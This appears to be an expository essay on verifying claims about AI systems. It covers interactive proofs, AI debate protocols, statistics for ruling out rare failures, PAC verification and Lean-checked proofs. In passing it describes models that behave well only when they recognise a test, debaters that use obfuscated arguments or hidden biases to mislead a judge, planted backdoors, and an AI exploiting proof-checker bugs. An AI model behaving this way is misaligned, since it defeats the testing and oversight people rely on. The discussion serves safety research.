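IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time checker. Adi Shamir proved that IP equals PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, coNP, Σ₂ and every higher level of the polynomial hierarchy, and most theorists believe it is much larger than NP. A fast checker that can ask questions can therefore confirm universal claims and claims of the form "some method works in every case".

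The main idea behind the proof came from Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. Consider the formula "x and y, and not x", which is false whatever x and y are. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, multiply for "and", and write 1 − x for "not x". The formula becomes g(x, y) = xy(1 − x), and the claim that nothing satisfies it becomes the claim that the four values of g, for x and y equal to 0 or 1, add up to 0. The prover can show this as follows:

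1. The prover adds up g over y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, x(1 − x). The checker confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 0.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's polynomial gives 5 × (1 − 5) = −20, so the prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = −20. It sends g(5, y) = −20y, and the checker confirms that the values at 0 and 1 add up to −20.
3. The checker picks a random number for y, say 3, and works out g(5, 3) from the formula. The answer is −60, which matches −20 × 3.

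Suppose the formula is "x and y", which is true when both are true, and a dishonest prover claims that nothing satisfies it. An honest prover would first send x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. The dishonest prover needs them to add up to 0, so it has to send something else, such as 2x − 1. The two expressions are equal only at x = 1, so unless the checker happens to pick 1, the prover has to defend another false sum. In the last step the checker works out the value without help and exposes the lie. With 50 variables this takes 50 rounds, while trying every case would mean checking more than a quadrillion cases.

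This method has two drawbacks for checking research. An honest prover may need an astronomical amount of time to compute its messages. The checker also needs the formula, because the last step put 5 and 3 into an expression whose inputs were supposed to mean true or false. If the last step is a lawyer's opinion on whether a contract clause is fair, there is no formula to put a 5 into. Theorists call a source like the lawyer an oracle, or a black box, because a checker can question it but can't see how it works. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult a black box.

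A single prover can be enough in special cases. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) constructed interactive proofs for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, so the checker can spot-check the answers. They also constructed one for oracles that are low-degree polynomials, which have values at inputs such as 5 as well as at 0 and 1. They cite a proof that no single-prover method works for every computation with an oracle, since the checker has to check every answer if the result depends on all of them being right.

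### Debate

Adding a second prover removes the need for a formula. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a debate in which two AI systems each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the winner. Developers would train the systems to win, hoping that honesty is the best way to do so.

Their theorem replaces the human judge with any polynomial-time algorithm and lets the debaters compute without limit. If Alice makes one statement and the judge then decides, debate can settle problems in NP, with her statement as the witness. If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply, and debate can settle problems in Σ₂. Each further turn adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy, and a polynomial number of turns is enough for all of PSPACE. The result also holds when the judge is a black box.

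Irving and his co-authors illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to say how many of them are below 500 and how many are above. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits her count for that range the same way, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. If Alice tells the truth throughout, Bob has no wrong count to point to. Doubling the range adds only one round.

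*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. Suppose a computation uses about a million logic gates, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate, one for Alice's value and two for the gate's inputs. More generally, for any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

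The original proposal also included a small experiment. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and two programs took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about a pixel's value. Irving and colleagues note that debate needs this kind of protection against lying. For example, a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

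"AI safety via debate" rests its whole proposal on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and says that only evidence can show where this holds. Its theorem in effect assumes the claim, because it gives one debater, Bob, enough computing power to find any lie.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Real AI systems have limited computing power, so in 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate that an honest side can always win with a reasonable amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They called it doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge are efficient.

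In their example, a researcher wants to combine the published studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan is to find the studies, discard those with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run a statistical analysis. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step. When a step needs human judgement, she estimates how people would judge it. She might estimate, for example, that three quarters of them would see a clear flaw in a certain study. Bob may stop her at any step. People then judge that step alone, and Alice wins if her estimate was close.

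The number of human judgements does not grow with the number of studies, but it does grow with the square of the result's sensitivity to small shifts in people's opinions. Even if such a shift can change the final result by no more than the same amount, people would have to give millions of answers about the disputed step with the constants in the published protocol. A practical version would presumably need far fewer.

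Alice also has to write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge. An AI system may reach a conclusion through a short argument that only another AI system could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people could judge may be far too long to produce. The prime-counting debate avoids this problem because Alice expands only the part that Bob challenges, but Bob has to know which part to challenge.

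In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that an honest debater, Bob, often can't identify the false step in a dishonest argument. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a challenge number far longer than RSA-896. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so both debaters know that it has factors. The dishonest debater, Alice, nevertheless claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but Bob can't tell which without learning something about the factors. If he picks one at random, Alice splits that range again. They end up arguing about a small range, where her claim that there is no factor is almost certainly true.

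Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both sides know that it contains a flaw, but neither can find it. If an argument has a thousand steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks a hundred at random has only a one-in-ten chance of finding the error. An honest argument can look the same, because it may also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can claim that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

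They doubted that the RSA example would fool a judge in practice, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor means little. They were more worried by debates between people on physics questions about icebergs, trains and balls on strings, where dishonest debaters could build obfuscated arguments for every question studied. A dishonest debater would choose a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and had an even chance of being true if it were wrong, and then repeat this many times. The debater would end up either defending something true or having enough false assumptions to prove anything.

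These debates show that people can use the trick without solving any hard mathematics. They are not evidence of how often AI systems would learn it, but training that rewards winning creates an incentive to learn it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters can do only polynomial-time work, people can trust only conclusions in MA, the version of NP in which the checker may use random numbers and make occasional errors. Such a checker can already verify claims in MA from a written proof, without a debate. On this view, debate between realistic systems may save the judge a great deal of reading, but it does not bring the large theoretical gain from NP to PSPACE.

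### Arguments that survive mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job so that he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. Human judgement settles the last claim they reach.

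Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being the false one. His estimates imply that the whole argument fails, and Alice can't profit from objecting because she doesn't know which estimate is wrong. The researchers proved that Bob can always find estimates good enough to limit what a dishonest Alice gains, on average over many questions. The work he needs grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims at each step. For q claims, it includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

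However, Bob can also defeat some true arguments. If a conclusion needs a thousand steps to be right, he can say that each has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. None of his estimates is far enough off for Alice to win much by correcting it, but together they can defeat the whole argument. An honest Alice can therefore be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. More precisely, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

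For example, a claim might say that most published studies support a certain drug, when two thirds of them do. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to change sides to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20 percent chance of being wrong. This holds even if the studies tend to be wrong together, for instance because they share a faulty dataset.

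Stability was hard to define correctly. The main theorem in the first preprint had an error because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and are now coauthors. The July 2026 version has the corrected theorem.

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then simplified the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice says which of her smaller claims are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case she loses, or pick one of the claims at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument. He doesn't need to know which claims are false.

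Suppose Alice's conclusion needs support from a majority of 99 papers, or at least 50, and she says 66 support it. If fewer than 50 actually do, at least 17 of her 66 are false examples, and Bob will find one about a quarter of the time if he checks a paper from her list at random. If she had claimed exactly 50, a single false example would overturn the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

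The savings multiply when each paper's support rests on 99 further claims, each of those rests on 99 more, and so on. With five such levels, there are about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. If two thirds of the claims at every level support the conclusion, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates give a 99 percent chance of catching it. This guarantee applies to each question separately, whereas the 2025 protocol gives only an average across questions.

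They also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. For an argument with d levels and sensitivity ρ at each, Bob and the judge together need a number of judgements proportional to ρᵈ. When q smaller claims must all be true, ρ equals q, so they need about as many judgements as they would to check everything. Debate therefore saves almost no judgements on long chains of reasoning in which every step matters, unless Bob has some other way to find the flaw. Debate helps most when many separate pieces of evidence support the conclusion.

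Debaters also have some freedom over what else they tell the judge, even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, showed that a debater can stay accurate enough to win and still use small biases in its statements to pass on information about an unrelated question. The amount of information can grow with the number of rounds. Someone who delegates research could therefore get a correct verdict on one finding from a debate that also influences what the judge thinks about another.

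### What a research claim needs

Before anyone can use these methods on a research claim, the claim needs three things:

- A precise statement, so that there is something definite to be right or wrong about.
- A division into steps, such that the answers to the steps settle the claim.
- A reliable answer at the bottom, from a computation, an experiment or a human judgement.

Some claims in capabilities research are almost precise enough to check this way. The earlier claim that a training change halves the computation needed for a given test score becomes precise once the researchers name the model, the data and the test. It then divides into claims that the two training programs differ only in the stated change, that the recorded runs followed those programs, and that both models reached the score. Training consists largely of matrix multiplications, so a checker could apply Freivalds' method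 to the recorded steps, with some allowance for rounding, and run the test again to confirm the scores. It is harder to check whether the researchers tuned the old method as carefully as the new one, and this may require human judgement. Interactive proofs also exist for some claims about what a learner has found in data, including those in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024).

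Now take the alignment claim that an AI system trained through debate is safe to release. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute worked out how a developer might argue for this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They divided it into four claims, all of which the developer must defend:

- Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
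- At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes on at most a small fraction ε of questions.
- The error rate will not rise after release, given continued training.
- A system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

This divides the claim into steps, and an error rate is much more precise than the word "safe". But a reliable answer at the final step is mostly missing. Developers can test for an equilibrium by training the debaters further and seeing whether they improve. However, the claim covers every strategy the debaters could adopt, and further training tries only some of them.

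The limit on mistakes depends on human judgements being reliable enough. Random errors do little harm. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they all share a false belief, asking more of them doesn't help, and the debaters learn to appeal to that belief. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies such shared errors as a weak point of debate and discusses protocol changes that might partly compensate for them.

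The claim about unacceptable outcomes is still imprecise because someone has to specify which outcomes are unacceptable. A low average error rate is also not enough to establish it. A system that answers 100,000 questions with an error rate of one in a thousand gives about 100 wrong answers. These might all be harmless, but one could be advice to switch off the software that monitors the system. The sketch concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

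## Claims about everything a model might do

A distributional claim is about how often a model behaves in some way across a range of situations, such as the claim that an AI system answers at most a small fraction of questions wrongly. A single transcript can't prove such a claim, and can refute it only when the fraction is zero, which makes it the universal claim that the model never answers wrongly. People usually support both kinds of claim with a long series of tests in which nothing went wrong. A checker then has to ask how many tests are enough and whether they resemble real use.

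### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and a tester tries it on n of those uses, chosen independently at random. The probability that every trial succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. If every trial does succeed, the tester can reject a failure rate of p with 95 percent confidence when this probability is below 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

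If a model doesn't fail in 300 trials, that supports a failure rate below 1 percent. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so supporting the one-in-a-million claim takes about 4.7 million trials with no second failure. Showing that the model sometimes fails takes only one failure, which anyone can check by reading the transcript.

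Three million clean trials are much less reassuring if people will use the model ten million times. A failure rate just under one in a million would still produce about ten failures, and the probability of none would be about one in 22,000. A 95 percent chance of no failures in ten million uses requires a failure rate below about one in 195 million. By the rule of three, supporting that bound takes about 580 million clean trials, or 58 for every use.

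Ten million uses is also a small number. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. They calculate that a model that fails once in a million queries, on average, will produce about one harmful output a day if it answers a million queries a day.

Running three million trials may be practical when the answers are short. If each trial is a programming task that takes a day, they add up to more than 8,000 years of running time, though a developer can run many at once. Someone would also have to judge the results, which at one minute each would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

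A checker who starts from nothing needs as many trials to show that the model rarely fails as a developer with good grounds for the claim, which here means three million. The checker may still do less work overall, because the developer also had to build a model that passes.

### Checking the developer's log

The developer can hand over a log of the three million trials, with a transcript and a verdict for each. Suppose the checker picks 300 records at random and judges them again. The rule of three applies here too, with records in place of trials. If the developer has marked failures as successes in 1 percent of the records, the probability that the sample contains none of these is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The checker has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false verdict.

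But 1 percent of three million records is 30,000 failures, and a developer who claims a failure rate below one in a million probably has far fewer to hide. Thirty hidden failures would make the true rate about ten times the claimed one, and a checker who sampled 300 random records would miss all of them 99.7 percent of the time. If only one failure were hidden, the chance of finding it would be 300 in three million, or one in ten thousand. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it, the checker would have to judge 95 percent of the log again. One hidden failure would hardly change an estimate of the failure rate, but it would refute the claim that the model never failed in testing.

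A log saves the checker from having to run the trials, which matters a lot if each one took a day. It helps little when judging the trials takes most of the work. The developer may also have left out trials that failed, like the researcher who reports only one lucky run in twenty. The checker can prevent this by choosing the inputs and random numbers before the trials begin, then rerunning a few trials afterwards to confirm that they produce the recorded transcripts.

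Logs are more useful when someone else has a reason to search them. As Christiano suggested for flaws in software, a second AI system could read all three million records and show a person the few that look worst. This works only if the second system can recognise the failures and has no incentive to hide them.

A checker can also test whoever judges the records. Gur and colleagues prove that a method like this works for machine learning. Their checker has many unlabeled examples and a smaller number whose correct labels it knows. It shuffles them together, asks an untrusted prover to label them all, and compares the prover's answers with the labels it knows. The prover can't tell which labels the checker knows, so it will probably be caught if it mislabels more than a small fraction ε of the examples. The number of known labels the checker needs grows with 1/ε but not with the complexity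 of what it wants to learn. A few thousand are enough for an ε of 1 percent.

In this setting a few wrong labels do no harm, because they barely change which rule fits the data best. But when the claim is that a model never fails, one wrong label can hide a failure that disproves it. For rare failures, the checker would do better to plant known failures and see whether the judge finds them. If the checker hides 100 among three million records, a judge who overlooks a tenth of all failures will almost certainly miss at least one of the planted ones. But the planted failures have to look like real ones, and it is hard to write realistic examples of a failure that nobody has seen.

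### Proofs about distributions

The checker in these examples needed about as many observations as the developer. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) examines when a checker can manage with fewer. Its framework, PAC verification, builds on Leslie Valiant's theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning.

The data are pairs (x, y), where y is 0 or 1, drawn from a source that the checker can only sample. A hypothesis h is a rule for predicting y from x, and L(h) is the probability that h is wrong about a new pair. L(H) is the lowest error rate of any hypothesis in a class H. A prover offers h and claims that it is nearly as accurate as the best in the class, meaning L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε. As in other interactive proofs, an honest prover should nearly always convince the checker, and a dishonest one should have little chance of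 getting a worse hypothesis accepted.

The checker can easily verify half of the prover's claim, the error rate L(h), by testing h on random examples. Estimating L(h) to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. The other half is harder to check because it is a universal claim, that no hypothesis in H does much better than h. Knowing that h is wrong 15 percent of the time doesn't show whether it is among the best in H or among the worst.

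This difficulty disappears when everyone knows that some hypothesis in H is almost perfect, because the checker then only has to test whether h is almost perfect too. Learning such a hypothesis takes at least on the order of d/ε samples, where d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. The checker needs on the order of 1/ε² samples regardless of d, so the checking advantage can be arbitrarily large.

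Without that knowledge, the prover has to show that every hypothesis does badly. Suppose H contains every rule that predicts a student will pass an exam if they studied more than t hours. The prover reports that 10 percent of students studied less than five hours and passed, and another 10 percent studied more than eight hours and failed. A cut-off of eight hours or less is wrong about everyone in the second group, and a higher cut-off is wrong about everyone in the first. So every rule in H is wrong about at least 10 percent of students, and the checker only has to confirm two percentages.

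If each of d schools has its own cut-off, the prover sends d pairs of percentages. For classes like this, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the checker needs only about √d samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, while learning takes about d. With a million schools, that is roughly a thousand samples instead of a million. But the guarantee is weaker, since the checker can only be sure of an error rate within about twice the best.

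The square root comes from counting coincidences. Suppose the prover claims that students are spread evenly over a million schools, when half the schools are empty. A sample of 5,000 students contains about 12.5 million pairs. About 12 of those pairs will share a school if the claim is true, and about 25 will if half the schools are empty. A few thousand students are enough to tell the difference, but finding out which schools are empty takes a sample on the order of a million.

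For some other classes, checking takes almost as many samples as learning. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed one in which learning takes about d samples, again ignoring logarithmic factors, and checking takes at least on the order of d. In the hard case, the right label is always 1, and each hypothesis wrongly labels half of the possible inputs 0. The best hypothesis is the one whose wrong half comes up least often. To confirm that a hypothesis is the best, the checker has to learn a great deal about how often different inputs come up.

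Mutreja and Shafer then proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (2022) that no class allows more than a quadratic saving. The checker needs at least on the order of √d labelled samples unless it can assume that some hypothesis is nearly perfect. Suppose the labels come either from coin tosses or from a fixed rule in the class. The checker can tell which only when an input appears more than once, since coin tosses may give it different labels and a fixed rule never does. With d equally likely inputs, repeats become likely only after about √d samples. In a revised version, Mutreja and Shafer raised the bound to √d/ε².

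They also found a procedure that comes close to the bound when the hypotheses are unions of d intervals on a line. The honest prover uses on the order of d² samples, although learning takes only about d. Producing a result that others can check with little data can therefore take more data than producing the result alone.

In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) closed the remaining gap for intervals with a checker that needs on the order of √d/ε² samples. They also extended the method to k separate rectangles, where the number of samples grows as k^(6/7) times powers of log k. This reduction is mostly theoretical, because for a million rectangles in two dimensions, k^(6/7) is about seven times smaller than k, but the logarithmic factor is about 190.

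Checking that an unknown source of data matches a known one can take an impractical number of samples. Testing whether strings of n bits are uniformly random takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, or about a quadrillion for 100 bits. The number becomes manageable if the checker only needs to find differences that some rule in a limited class could detect. For example, a medical researcher might ask whether any small decision tree picks out a group that is unusually common among patients with a disease. For a class with VC dimension d, detecting a difference of size ε takes at most on the order of d/ε² samples. A developer could use this method to check whether test questions resemble real ones, but it would miss any difference that no rule in the class can detect.

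These savings are all in d, which measures how rich the class is, and none makes rare failures easier to rule out. Suppose one model never fails and another fails once in a million uses. A dishonest prover can send the same messages about the second model that an honest prover would send about the first. The checker can tell them apart only by seeing a failure, and the probability that n random samples include one is at most n in a million. So a checker that can only sample the model's behaviour still needs about three million trials, however it questions the prover.

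Proof that a company followed its training procedure would not remove this requirement. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a company can carry out the promised computation correctly on good data and still end up with a poor model.

### What random tests leave out

The rule of three applies only to uses like the ones in the test. Suppose 1 percent of real uses are of a kind that nobody tested, and the model fails in one of every thousand of them. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 100,000, ten times the one-in-a-million limit that the rule gives for three million clean trials.

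Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A bound on that probability for one wording may therefore be useless for another. But they also found that careful measurements on one set of questions could predict average and worst-case risk on questions the models had not seen.

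A model that recognises tests is a more serious problem. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every thousand real uses but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it fails to recognise only one test in 10,000. Its failure rate in tests is then one in ten million. It has about a 74 percent chance of passing three million trials without a failure, in which case the tester will put its failure rate below one in a million when the true rate is one in a thousand. More tests of the same kind would eventually produce a failure, but the measured rate would still be 10,000 times lower than the rate in real use.

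Testers can reduce both problems by drawing their samples from real use, for example by releasing the model to a small group and reviewing what it does. A model can't behave differently in a test that is identical to real use. But testers then learn of a failure only after it has happened, and the bound holds only as long as people keep using the model in the same way.

Rare failures are more dangerous when someone is attacking the model, because attackers choose their inputs. If a model gives away a password in response to one prompt in 10²⁰, random testing will never find that prompt, and ordinary users will never type it. An attacker who finds it can use it every time. Hammond and Adam-Day draw the same distinction for AI systems that check computer code. Training a checker for low average error produces one that is usually right about new code, although a clever prover might still fool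 it. Training for low worst-case error is meant to produce a checker that is hard to fool with any code. They consider low worst-case error the better aim where safety is critical, but most machine learning aims for low average error.

### Proving it from the network itself

A checker who has the network's parameters, and not just its answers, might try to prove that the network never fails. Testing every input would take too long. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give figures for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. It works with 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of only ten tokens. Checking them all at a billion sequences a second would take more than 10³⁰ years.

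A proof would have to cover many inputs at once. In the simple networks that Marro and Lombardi studied, each unit either passes on a number or replaces it with zero. Once the checker knows which units do which, the network reduces to a linear formula whose largest possible value is easy to find. But over a range of inputs, some units can usually do either. With k such units there can be up to 2ᵏ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Good software rules out most cases without examining them one by one, but no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Since the problem is coNP-complete, no polynomial-time method exists if P ≠ NP.

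Faster tools calculate a range for each unit's output, which loses some precision. Suppose two units always output the same number, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a tool that keeps only the two ranges can establish only that it lies between −1 and 1. Such errors can build up from layer to layer until the tool can't determine whether the network is safe, even when it is. Hammond and Adam-Day observe that traditional verification methods do not scale to the most powerful AI systems.

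Even with unlimited computing power, the checker would need a mathematical statement to prove. "The output stays below 5" is one, but "the model does not deceive its user" is not. A developer could replace the second statement with "a certain judging program never labels the output deceptive". A proof of that would be only as reliable as the judging program, because it would still hold if the model produced deceptive outputs that the program failed to label.

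Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can plant certain flaws in a model that no efficient test will find.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Because testing directly for rare failures takes so many samples, some researchers try to predict them from smaller ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures a query's "elicitation probability", the probability that the model's answer will show a certain behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request almost every time and still have a small probability of complying. This probability is more informative than a single refusal because it shows how close the model came to failing.

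The researchers estimate how the highest probability in a sample grows with the number of queries. Suppose it is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. In general, the researchers assume that the magnitude of the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks as a power of the number of queries, as extreme value theory predicts under certain conditions. They fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample.

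They tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, although 72 percent were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by a factor of thousands on average. The forecasts were too low, the dangerous direction, 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 percent of the time.

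Forecasts were better in another test, where the researchers gave a model different instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by about 15 percent on average. They were off by a factor of about 1.5 on questions where no instruction in the sample had pushed that probability above one half, and these are the questions where a developer would need a forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does when it can act.

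Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as they sampled. They assumed that later queries come from the same source as the sample and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. They think the trend would continue to much larger numbers of queries, but did not test this. The method also relies on some queries coming close to causing a failure. If only one secret phrase sets off a backdoor, every other query may have practically no chance of triggering it, and the sample would not reveal the risk.

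Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of failure for one question at a time. They asked five open models 313 harmful questions without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the questions harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74 percent of the questions received at least one harmful answer.

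An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many answers, even rare mistakes could matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of questions would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. But only 17.9 percent of questions received a flagged answer from another model, Olmo-3-7B, so the judge can't have wrongly flagged much more than one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. Unless the judge made more mistakes with Llama, most of the increase is probably real.

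The researchers used importance sampling to avoid having to sample 10,000 answers. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model does so in half of its tries. The original is 5,000 times less likely to give a harmful answer, so each one from the altered model counts as about 1/5,000 of an answer. Multiplying one half by 1/5,000 gives the original rate of one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing.

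Yang and colleagues took this further by retraining a copy of the model to make a chosen event more common. They studied more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in two small models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They chose events, such as the appearance of particular tokens in the output, whose true probabilities they could find by other means. For events of this kind with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after counting the retraining. With 128 samples per estimate, 95 percent of estimates for the smaller model's rarest events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

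That is a large improvement on the rule of three, made possible because the researchers could use the model's parameters and exact output probabilities. But each estimate is for a fixed prompt, so it does not cover the variety of prompts users might type. The events were also much easier to define than deception or a plan to escape oversight.

Importance sampling can also miss failures. If retraining makes one kind of failure common but leaves another kind rare, and the original model is more likely to produce the second kind, a modest sample will usually contain only the first and the estimate will be too low. Large overestimates are much less likely, because the estimate can't be negative and is right on average. It will be at least ten times too high at most one time in ten. A critic can therefore use an altered copy of the model to show that failures are common, and a checker can confirm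 this with a few hundred samples. An altered copy is weaker evidence that failures are rare, because a dishonest developer may have picked one that misses the most likely failures.

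## Evidence from mathematics done by AI

Mathematicians often prove claims about infinitely many cases. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is a claim about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. A computer could find a trillion of these zeros in the predicted place without ruling out an exception further along. A proof rules out any exception, and a reader only has to check its steps. In 2026 AI systems proved this hypothesis and hundreds of other results, and people recorded how long some of the proofs took to check.

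### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof contains every step in a form that a program can check. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, is the most popular tool for this among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). Its library, Mathlib, holds a large body of already formalised mathematics that new proofs can build on.

Lean treats a proof as an object that a program can inspect. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If h is such a function and a is a proof of A, then h(a) is a proof of B. To check h(a), Lean checks that h accepts proofs of A and that a is a proof of A. A long proof combines a huge number of steps that are about this simple.

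People rarely write these objects by hand. They use commands called tactics, which search for the steps and assemble the proof, or they let an AI system do it. A small program called the kernel then checks the result. A faulty tactic or a dishonest AI system may fail to produce a proof, but it can't get a false theorem past a kernel that works correctly. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, calls this design a natural fit for mathematics done with AI. People who rely on the result have to trust only that the kernel is sound and that the theorem it checked is the one they intended.

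Kernel bugs became a practical worry in 2026, when AI models got good at finding them. Some past bugs allowed proofs that 0 = 1, from which any statement follows. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws, but that he sees no sign of this. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless someone asked it to.

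Breitner, who works on Lean, responded to the bugs by creating con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. A bug in the compiler that built con-leche could also cause errors. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two languages' compilers are very unlikely to share the same bug. The extra safety takes little time, because con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

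### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17.4 million lines of Lean and also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions. Alpöge released no version for people to read. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

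In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. By the afternoon of November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had answered all of them:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended one? Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
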